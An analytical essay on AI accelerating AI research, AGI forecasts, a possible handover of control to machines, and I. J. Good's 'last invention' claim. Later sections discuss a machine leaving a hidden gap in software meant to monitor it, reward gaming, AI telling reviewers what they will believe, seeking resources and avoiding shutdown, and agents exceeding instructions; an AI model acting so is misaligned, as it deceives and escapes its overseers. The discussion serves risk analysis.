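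METR based its overall judgement partly on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Anthropic's public estimate in August was slightly lower, "not yet by a factor of 2", but METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the document containing that estimate. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

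Faster progress is evidence of feedback only if AI caused it. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it by October. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. New ideas from people can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration across the industry in three of four measures, apparently because developers had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores for these models rose two to three times as fast as those for other models, which could have happened without AI doing the research.

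Staff impressions are a poor guide to AI's contribution. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. Its trial in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers take 19 per cent longer on their tasks (METR 2026), and Kwa notes that the same programmers believed the tools had made them faster. METR thinks AI probably does speed programmers up now, but people's sense of how much may still be unreliable.

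Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar figure by another route. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on both its software and the computing power that goes into training it. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
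2. Research on software needs both labour and computers for experiments. If they matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary increase may be about tenfold.

Cotra notes that her estimate matches the polls surprisingly well, but her range is wide and the polls are very rough, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Her third step matters more than the total. If ideas get harder to find and the human workforce grows no faster than before, AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the pace at double.

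If AECI scores are a fair measure of software, METR's result can be compared with Naam's using the formula for s. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. Without AI, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.6. If the pace has settled there, s is roughly 0.4, which is two to four times Naam's figure but less than half of what the loop needs to sustain itself.

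But the pace may not have settled. A feedback loop strong enough to run away would also pass through 1.9 on its way up, so a single measurement can't distinguish it from one that levels off there. Cotra leans towards further acceleration and says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that each increase in speed feeds fully into the next, which is disputed. Forecasts that assumed weak feedback, however, seem to have been too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

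*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described early signs of such contributions. If AI learns to do that work, s will rise, and the pace at Anthropic should go well beyond double. If computing power is already the limit, the pace should level off even as AI takes over more of the labour. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks that would help to decide between these outcomes, but Anthropic redacted them because they could help other developers go faster.

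## Whether AGI will arrive this century and whether the handover would come with it

METR's finding that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before has led several forecasters to expect AGI sooner. The arrival of AGI might not give machines the main role in techno-cultural change, though. A machine could match people at all intellectual work while people still decided what it worked on and which of its results to use.

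### How earlier forecasts fared

In a 1965 passage that Vinge quotes, Good called it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge wrote in 1993 that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge added fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. It did not happen before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away.

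Kurzweil predicts that AI will reach human level by 2029. He defines human level as the ability to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person through conversation. He expects the singularity, which he defines as the merger of human and machine intelligence, around 2045.

Experts polled in 2012 and 2013 gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). In *Making AI Inevitable*, Mark Fisher and John Severini of Georgetown University question how representative the respondents were. About 68 per cent of them came from conferences the pollsters had run, and people who expect AGI are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

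All these forecasts placed the event roughly 25 to 40 years ahead, which suggests that AGI may always seem about a generation away. If that were the only pattern, the expected date would get about a year later every year, but recently it has become earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two large surveys of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 38 years away, and 2047 in the 2023 survey, 24 years away.

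Most forecasts of AI progress over the past two years have been too conservative. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress most, followed by AI experts. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and the advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

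Company leaders can still be wrong about AGI itself. According to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, Elon Musk expected it by the end of 2026, which is less than four weeks away. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in January 2025 company leaders saw a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2026, but that their definition of it was unclear. It also warns that skill at forecasting current events might not carry over to forecasting a new kind of technology decades ahead.

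### Current forecasts and what they are forecasts of

Leaders of AI companies still give some of the earliest dates. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 Hassabis had given a range of three to five years. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has also brought forward a forecast he had held for nearly two decades.

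Outside the companies, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the estimates of the AI Futures Project, which models AI progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the answers a panel gave in April and May. The most recent large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues found is the one from 2023.

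| Forecaster | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | In two to three years, so about 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", an agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental tasks and could automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
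| Expert panel, spring 2026 | A commercial system that beats nine in ten professionals at 90% or more of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100, and if so, probably by 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 |

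The last two rows are 69 years apart, though they come from the same survey. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. But respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, and machines that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the wording. Thinking about particular occupations may remind people of difficulties that the word "task" does not. Even when the definition stayed the same, the researchers' answers shifted by 10 to 15 years depending on how the question was asked.

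Hassabis and Legg give similar dates for AGI, but they may mean quite different machines. Legg's minimal AGI has to do what ordinary people can do. Hassabis proposes an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Almost no human could pass, so a machine could meet Legg's standard and fail Hassabis's. The test would also give some evidence of whether a machine could set the direction of research, because part of Einstein's achievement was seeing that gravity needed a new theory.

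The panel gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI will arrive this century, with a median date of 2050 if it does. This implies a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and an even chance by around 2057. These estimates are rough because they combine the medians of two separate answers. Superforecasters on the panel also gave 80 per cent for this century, with a conditional median of 2047.

These dates may be too late. The panel expected the best model by the end of 2026 to succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. The panel also answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic and most of the year's famous results in mathematics.

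The AI Futures Project has the opposite problem, because its dates move a great deal with each new piece of evidence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August Kokotajlo gave an even chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. That means a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. By November the whole team expected it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

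METR's report was the main reason for that change, although its estimate of the speed-up is very uncertain. The team's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. That is a good record for such a bold forecast, but it is a reason to expect that the team's newest dates will also prove somewhat early.

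AGI this century seems likely. Even the panel, whose members have tended to underestimate progress, gives it an 80% chance. The remaining 74 years also leave time for several failed approaches and long pauses. AGI before 2030 is plausible on the looser definitions but much less certain, because it depends on whether AI's recent progress extends to work that is hard to check.

### What one fast-moving benchmark measures

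Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of whether AI can work out unfamiliar problems, show how fast recent progress has been. The player enters a small game-like world without instructions and has to discover by experiment what the controls do and how to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the best AI models scored less than 1 per cent. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent.

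These scores count against the idea that AI can only repeat what it has seen, because the test is built around unfamiliar situations. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with software adapted to OpenAI's models. The surrounding software made a difference of nearly 30 points, so the score doesn't measure the model alone. Developers also work hard to do well on prominent tests, and Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach the ceiling within two years of release.

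ARC-AGI-3 does not measure whether a system can run a project for months, handle physical objects, persuade a committee or notice that a question is worth asking. The designers chose each game's winning condition, so a system that wins has shown that it can discover someone else's goal, but not that it can set its own. The rise in scores from under 1 per cent to more than 70 removes one reason for thinking that AGI is far away, but it is little evidence of who will direct the systems that pass.

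### Why experts with the same facts disagree

Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about AGI are mostly about history and philosophy, not about the technology. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AGI to transform society, with "skeptics", who doubt it, and trace the split to three questions:

- Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could people recognise it if it did?
- Over what period can anyone sensibly predict technology?
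- Will innovations come faster than the bottlenecks they have to overcome?

Fisher and Severini describe three possibilities for the last question, much the same as those in the model of research feedback: progress accelerates, stays steady or slows down.

Kurzweil has long argued with the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data he used in his 2005 book. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the record, while Modis sees the middle of an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The two shapes look alike until the levelling starts. Modis's method has sometimes failed. In 2005 he fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent of people, but in the United States it is now around 92 per cent and still rising.

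Current forecasters disagree in the same way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares people who expected AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task by 2030 with people who expected this later. Both groups predicted the 2025 benchmark scores about equally well. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, disagree about what high scores imply. Accuracy in predicting benchmark scores a year ahead is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in predicting when AGI will arrive.

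Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts most of METR's findings but not the conclusion that Lifland and colleagues draw from them. Lifland and colleagues treat the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything as another research problem. Tadepalli replies that this step may depend on collecting data in other fields, which automated AI research might not speed up, and that METR's report contains no evidence about this. The objection is correct, and it identifies the weakest part of the forecast for 2027. An AI cannot learn from experiments on its own code how patients respond to a treatment or how a court will receive an argument.

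Fisher and Severini think the questions may never be fully answerable. That seems too pessimistic about the third one, since measurements of how much AI speeds up research could help answer it. The first question also matters less to a handover than to AGI, because something can drive change without real understanding, as natural selection did. But they are right that technical expertise alone doesn't settle these disputes. They add that belief in AGI is partly self-fulfilling, because companies and states that think it inevitable race to build it first.

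### What separates AGI from a handover

Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a system gains an ability from when people deploy it and when it transforms society. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, separates six dates that people confuse when discussing timelines, including the arrival of an ability, its first large effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A handover in the strong sense, one that people could not reverse, would be complete only at that last point.

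The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also seems to think AGI could exist for some time without changing the world as much as the rise of humans did. On average, its experts gave an 11 per cent chance that AI's effect by 2040 will reach the top of a ten-level scale, a level comparable to the rise of humans. Their answers about AGI imply a roughly 20 per cent chance that it will arrive by 2039. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, since the first is a mean and the second combines medians.

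At least four things could hold a handover back after AGI arrives.

The first is computing power. Suppose that all the suitable computers in the world could run a million copies of the first AGI, each doing one person's work, and that computing power keeps tripling every year. The copies would outnumber the world's roughly ten million full-time researchers in just over two years, but would take more than six to reach a billion. Machines could therefore take over invention well before they could do most office work. More efficient software would shorten both periods. A high running cost would lengthen them, because a company has little reason to replace a scientist with a machine that costs five times as much.

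Wide use of AI matters most for culture, because customs depend on people adopting them, and AI has so far spread through workplaces gradually. Axios points out that even if an intelligence explosion happened quickly inside AI companies, it could take far longer to change daily life.

Most definitions of AGI leave out physical production. A system that meets the panel's definition may be unable to do physical work, and its inventions would still need factories, laboratories and building sites. But people could do that work on the machines' instructions, so a shortage of robots would slow change without keeping people in charge of it. The shortage matters more to the removal test, because machines that depend on human labor could not keep going without people.

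The fourth is permission to spend money, start experiments, approve designs and choose what to work on next. Owners and governments can withhold that permission from any system, however capable, for as long as they can enforce the decision. Permission matters most under the direction test, because a machine that has computers, users and factories does not yet have the main role if people seriously evaluate every choice before it acts.

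### Within a year, over decades, or before AGI

A handover could happen within a year of AGI only if all four obstacles are small when AGI arrives. Suppose that one spring a company finishes a system that meets the panel's definition and costs less than a professional's salary. The company already has enough computers for several million copies, and its customers get the new system as an update to a product they use every day. At first the copies work on AI research and choose their own experiments. By summer two rivals have similar systems, and all three companies stop requiring human approval of research plans because each week of waiting puts them behind.

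Drug makers, film studios and ministries then let the systems propose and rank projects, and managers approve lists too long for them to read. People still run the trials and build the factories, but machines choose which ones. By the next spring, machines have the main role in technology under the tests of labour and direction, though they would still fail the removal test. Culture would probably lag, since a year is a short time for new customs to spread.

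The least believable part of this story is that people would give permission, because many institutions would have to stop checking within months. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worries that AI systems could take over without permission. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks this could happen within six to twelve months and calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz thinks losing control in 2027 is possible but unlikely.

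The handover could also take decades. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030 at five times the cost of human labour, so companies use it only for their hardest problems. After a serious accident, the leading countries agree that a qualified person must approve every research programme, new drug and public policy. Costs fall, and by 2040 machines do most of the work, but people still reject many of the machines' proposals. Governments then relax the rules one field at a time, beginning with chip design, where machines have an excellent record. Universities train fewer reviewers each decade, and by 2070 few people can judge a proposal in any advanced field. By then the main role has passed to machines, but the handover has taken forty years and has no clear date.

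This version depends on rules that hold despite competition between companies and between countries. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says the world does not yet have the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Without such tools, the forty-year period could be much shorter.

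The handover could also begin before any system qualifies as AGI. An AI might be superhuman at mathematics, programming, chip design and chemistry but unable to manage a hospital ward or negotiate a lease, and so fail every definition in the table. Companies might still let it choose which materials to develop and which abilities to give its successors, because its choices have turned out better than theirs. Other systems might write most songs and news summaries and decide who hears or reads them. People would remain better at thousands of jobs, but those jobs would produce little new technology or culture. The main role would have passed to a collection of systems with uneven abilities, much as natural selection once held it without any intelligence.

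The first part of this is close to what Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027, when AI could take over AI research before it can do all white-collar work. If Tadepalli is right about the need for data from other fields, that stage could last for years. A handover in AI research alone would be narrow, but it would affect what machines can do in every other field. This makes AGI a poor warning sign. People who wait for a system to pass some general test before asking who directs research may ask too late. If they treat a pass as the singularity, they may also give up control they still have.

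### Claims that the singularity has already begun

Several heads of AI companies said in 2026 that the singularity had begun or was near, but they did not mean the same thing.

- Sam Altman, who said that we are now in it, argues that AI already amplifies human intelligence and helps to develop itself, according to Insights' *The Singularity Has Arrived* (2026). His definition is a feedback loop that has started.
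- Elon Musk gave as his reason that AI is "already superhuman at many things". This is a definition by ability, and a loose one, since by that standard the singularity might have begun with the pocket calculator.
- Demis Hassabis speaks of standing in the "foothills", which places the singularity itself still ahead, as his forecast for AGI does.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential", a phrase about the rate of progress. His company says that Claude already helps to build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research.

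Altman's claim has the best support, because METR thinks AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. But a loop that speeds up research does not necessarily lead to runaway improvement, and Axios reports that AI cannot yet repeatedly build better successors with minimal human guidance. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei can see unreleased models, so their judgement is useful, but they also lead companies whose value depends on investors believing that something extraordinary is close.

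None of these statements is evidence that machines now have the main role in techno-cultural change. VentureBeat, for example, wrote in late November that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", but it was referring to a threshold of speed. It also reported that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and have to make sense of the results. That was a fair account of the year's discoveries, in which AI did more and more of the work on goals that people had mostly chosen.

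Insights remarks that life still feels surprisingly ordinary for an age after the singularity. That is a reasonable objection to anyone who expected a sudden upheaval, but it is weak evidence about who drives change, because nearly every day would also feel ordinary if the handover took forty years.

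## In what sense AGI would be humanity's last invention

In 1965 Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", but only on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote this sentence often leave out the condition. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, for example, ends the sentence at "make". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat complains that writers also drop the paper's opening claim, that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good was partly to blame, because later in the paper, in a passage that Vinge quotes, he repeated the "last invention" claim without the condition.

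Even with the proviso restored, "last invention" can mean that people will no longer need to invent, that they will stop inventing, or that they will be unable to continue. Good meant that they would not need to. Goertzel makes the same claim about the first human-level AGI, a much less capable machine than Good's. He says that people will go on inventing, but that "if we do things right we won't need to". The title of Barrat's book, *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, suggests that people may be unable to continue because they are dead or powerless.

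| Claim about people after AGI | What it requires besides AGI |
|---|---|
| They don't need to invent | Machines can invent whatever people need, there are enough computers to run them, and people get the benefit |
| They stop inventing | People lose every reason to invent, including pay, curiosity and pleasure |
| They can't invent | Machines or their owners kill people or deprive them of the means, and nobody manages to prevent it |

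None of these follows from AGI alone. A machine that matches a good engineer adds one engineer to the world, and people would still need the others. Goertzel concludes that AGI would be the last necessary invention by supposing that the machine learns programming and AI theory, makes 10,000 copies of itself and rewrites its own mind, perhaps becoming more intelligent day by day. His version depends on the returns to research, which nobody has measured well. AGI could also become the last necessary invention more slowly, if companies build enough computers to run millions of human-level machines, even if those machines never become much cleverer.

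Whether humans would still need to invent anything depends partly on what they want. Even if machines supplied every medicine and material anyone asked for, a parliament that wanted a say in what machines invent might need new institutions, and it could not safely let the machines design the institutions meant to supervise them.

The worst case combines two of the readings. If machines got out of control, people would badly need to invent a way to stop them, but might be unable to.

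### Would people go on inventing?

If machines are better at inventing than people, it may seem obvious that people will stop. Economists have a standard objection, the principle of comparative advantage. It holds that everyone gains if each producer specialises in the work for which it gives up the least, even when one producer is better at everything. Suppose that people and machines can do the following in a year:

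| | Inventions | or routine designs | Cost of one invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of computing | 10 | 1,000 | 100 designs |
| One person | 1 | 10 | 10 designs |

A hypothetical machine is ten times as good as a person at inventing and a hundred times as good at routine design. For each invention, the machine gives up 100 designs it could have made instead, while a person gives up only 10.

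Suppose a society has one unit of computing and 100 people. If the machine invents and the people do routine work, they produce 10 inventions and 1,000 designs. If they swap jobs, they produce 100 inventions and the same 1,000 designs. People would then do all the inventing, even though machines were better at it.

Good gave one reason to think that the real numbers might look like this. In a line that organism.earth quotes, he wrote that machines do routine calculations faster and more accurately, but that "man has the advantage in imagination". But he was comparing people with the computers of his time, and his ultraintelligent machine would surpass people in imagination too. An editor's note to Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that people might have a more lasting advantage in some very difficult fields, where they might get useful clues from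 experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The note's example was psychical research, which has made little progress since.

The swap works less well when computing becomes plentiful. Suppose the society wants only 1,000 routine designs a year. One unit of computing supplies them all, and any further units can go to invention. With 11 units, machines make as many inventions as the 100 people do. With 1,001 units, machines make 10,000, and people are still inventing but account for only about 1 per cent of the total.

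The pay for inventing may also fall. Once some of the computers are inventing, what a person invents in a year is worth a tenth of what a unit of computing produces in that time. If a unit rents for $1 million a year, the inventor can earn $100,000, but if the rent drops to $10,000, the inventor earns only $1,000. A person's comparative advantage may be in a job that doesn't pay enough to live on.

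The comparative advantage in inventing can also shift to the machines. If better software lets a unit of computing make 200 inventions a year instead of 10, each invention takes the computing needed for only 5 designs. People should then leave inventing to the machines and do routine design, even though they are no worse at inventing than before. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest such a shift in fields where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's test of AI research suggests that the shift has gone less far elsewhere.

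A human inventor may also use up resources that machines need. If a machine needs 0.1 units of computing per invention and testing one person's invention takes 0.2 units, the machine could have made two inventions with the same computing, so the society would have more inventions if that person did something else. In this example, a person adds to the total only if testing their invention takes less than 0.1 units. Competition for laboratories, land and electricity can cause the same problem.

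The most serious difficulty is specific to invention. Inventing the zip fastener a second time is worth nothing, whereas a second haircut is as useful as the first because a different person gets it. The table adds a person's one invention a year to the machines' total, but it should count only if no machine has already found it. A few machines would leave plenty of ideas for people to find, but with millions of machines, a person might spend a year on a problem that one of them solved in the second week.

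Economists have reached different conclusions about work after AGI. Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that people could keep good jobs because computing would stay scarce and have better uses than replacing them. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), found that wages could rise forever if there were always harder tasks for people to move to, but would collapse once machines could do every task. In Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), wages settle at the value of the computing that could do the same work (a tenth of a unit in the example above). Labour's share of national income in his model falls towards zero, mostly because the rest of the economy keeps growing.

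Restrepo expects machines to take over all the work that growth depends on and to leave some other work to people. Since new technology drives growth, his model gives little support to the idea that people will keep inventing for a living, even if they can still earn money from other work.

### Asking the machine how to control it

Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make is true only if the machine is under control. Otherwise, people need at least one more invention, a method of controlling it. Good expected the machine to supply that method too, but a machine whose advice on control could be trusted would already be fairly well under control.

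Suppose engineers ask a new machine to design software that will monitor it. A docile machine would give them software that works, while one with other aims would leave a gap that only it knows about. If the machine is a much better designer than the engineers, they can't find the gap, so they can't tell which kind of machine they have. Good joked in 1962 that people would accept machines' political and economic suggestions provided they were sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes", though people would find it easier to judge the boxes than the suggestions.

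The engineers could improve their chances by asking machines from several companies to look for the gap, or by having an older, weaker machine they trust check the code. They could also demand a proof, which worked for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians could state precisely and briefly what had to be proved. But nobody has defined as precisely what it means for a machine to stay under human control.

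The proviso has another gap, because it covers only the first machine. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and advice on controlling the first might not apply to its successors. If each generation improved on the last by 10 per cent, a hundredfold improvement would take 49 generations. If each also had a 99 per cent chance of being as docile as the one before, the chance that all 49 would be docile would be only 61 per cent. The real chances would not be independent. They might be higher if docile machines took great care over their successors, as Chalmers hoped, but a small flaw might also grow as each machine copied and extended it.

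*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a better account of what control depends on: how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it to see what it is doing, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Unlike Good's proviso, these don't require people to trust anything the machine tells them.

### Why a machine that invents might not serve human aims

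A machine can pursue an aim without having feelings. Good's example was the homing missile, which behaves as if it were motivated. Giving a machine the aim people intended is difficult and can go wrong in several ways.

People usually have to train a machine on something they can measure. A drug company, for example, might reward an AI for finding compounds that pass a laboratory toxicity test. Some harmful compounds will pass because the test misses the harm they do. The AI earns the same reward for these as for safe compounds, and the harder it searches, the more of them it is likely to find.

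Training also acts on a machine's behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. An AI that tries to report the truth and one that tries to report whatever its reviewers will believe will give the same answers as long as the reviewers are right. Their answers begin to differ on questions the reviewers get wrong, which become more common as the machine's knowledge outgrows the reviewers' knowledge. The problem could therefore stay hidden until the machine was doing most of the inventing.

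Even a harmless aim can lead to conflict, because some things help with almost any aim. A machine built to prove theorems can prove more with more computers and electricity, and none if someone switches it off. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought indifference was a more plausible danger than a rebellion of resentful robots, which it dismissed as science fiction. It reasoned that people need scarce resources to survive and that machines may use the same resources for their own aims.

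These arguments show that a machine could have aims its makers did not intend, but not how likely this is. Developers can find and correct many mistakes, and models trained on human writing can at least partly infer what people mean by a request. In 2026, though, AI agents from several companies exceeded their instructions while working on assigned tasks, so the problem is no longer only theoretical.

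Much more would have to happen for AGI to be humanity's last invention because people were dead or powerless. The machines would need the means to harm people on a huge scale, and people would have to fail to stop them in time. As long as human crews run the power stations and chip factories, a machine that killed everyone would soon stop working. This dependence is a reason for a machine to wait, so it protects people only until robots can do that work.

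People could also become powerless without any violence, through the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Vinge thought physical extinction might not be the most frightening possibility. He mentions Drexler's suggestion that nanotechnology could do so much that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens.

### Do people still decide the pace?

People can put off building the next machine without the current one's co-operation. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. Amodei said that no particular incident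 prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was not good enough by January.

He called six weeks substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, though the team thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research, so its methods can keep improving in the meantime.

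The company also committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making AI more capable. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without any human intervention or understanding. This is close to the process that Good hoped would save humanity, but Amodei says, in a passage Lifland quotes, that it would be dangerous for any company to attempt.

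Forecasters have estimated what such waits would achieve:

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Lifland) | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90 days (Lifland) | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60 days (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days to superintelligence |

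Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the delay is modest because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures are not independent support for Lifland's. All these figures also depend on the assumption that the feedback from AI to AI research is strong, which is still disputed. If the feedback is weak, waiting makes less difference but is also less urgent.

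These delays are short by Amodei's own standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Gould and Bostock quote his hope that pacing might gain "an extra year or two", and 126 days is about a third of a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the September essay proposed slowing to 50, the new commitment amounts to slowing to 85, and the right thing to do is stop the car.

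Lifland also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the United States leads China by much less than that, he concludes that such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

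Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Two companies would both be safer if both slowed down, but each does better for itself by racing, whatever the other does. A promise to slow down helps only if each can check that the other is keeping it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this point to Fortune (2026) when he asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatories, says countries are under the same pressure as companies.

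Anthropic's delay shows that companies can resist the pressure and still decide when to train a model. OpenAI also paused training for a time in the summer, according to Axios. Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for the delay, since its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though a single day's price can move for many reasons. But companies have not yet shown that they can slow the whole field by more than a few days or weeks. If machines did the inventing, a decision with so little effect would leave people with little control over its speed.

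### Good's later doubt

Good eventually came to think that international competition would leave people unable to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. In 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award, he wrote a short biography of himself in the third person. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant for many years, later gave a copy to Barrat, who quotes it. The biography recalls the opening of the 1965 paper, about the survival of man, and says that Good "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'".

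The note is very likely genuine. Barrat is the only source for its wording, and he was writing a book that argued for the same conclusion, but he quotes the note at length and says how he got it. It also repeats a remark from the 1965 paper, that people would probably construct the "deus ex machina" in their own image.

Good had already written in 1959 that handing science over to machines might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. Barrat is therefore only partly right to present the note as a late change of heart, since Good changed his mind only about which outcome to expect. The note contains no new argument about how such machines would behave, so it adds little to the case that they would be dangerous, but it does show that Good no longer expected people to meet his proviso.

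### Inventing when machines do it better

Even if the machines were friendly and did as they were asked, some people would still feel that they had lost something. Turing raised this in 1951, in a passage that Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* He thought that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" even if people stayed in charge by cutting off the machines' electricity when it mattered.

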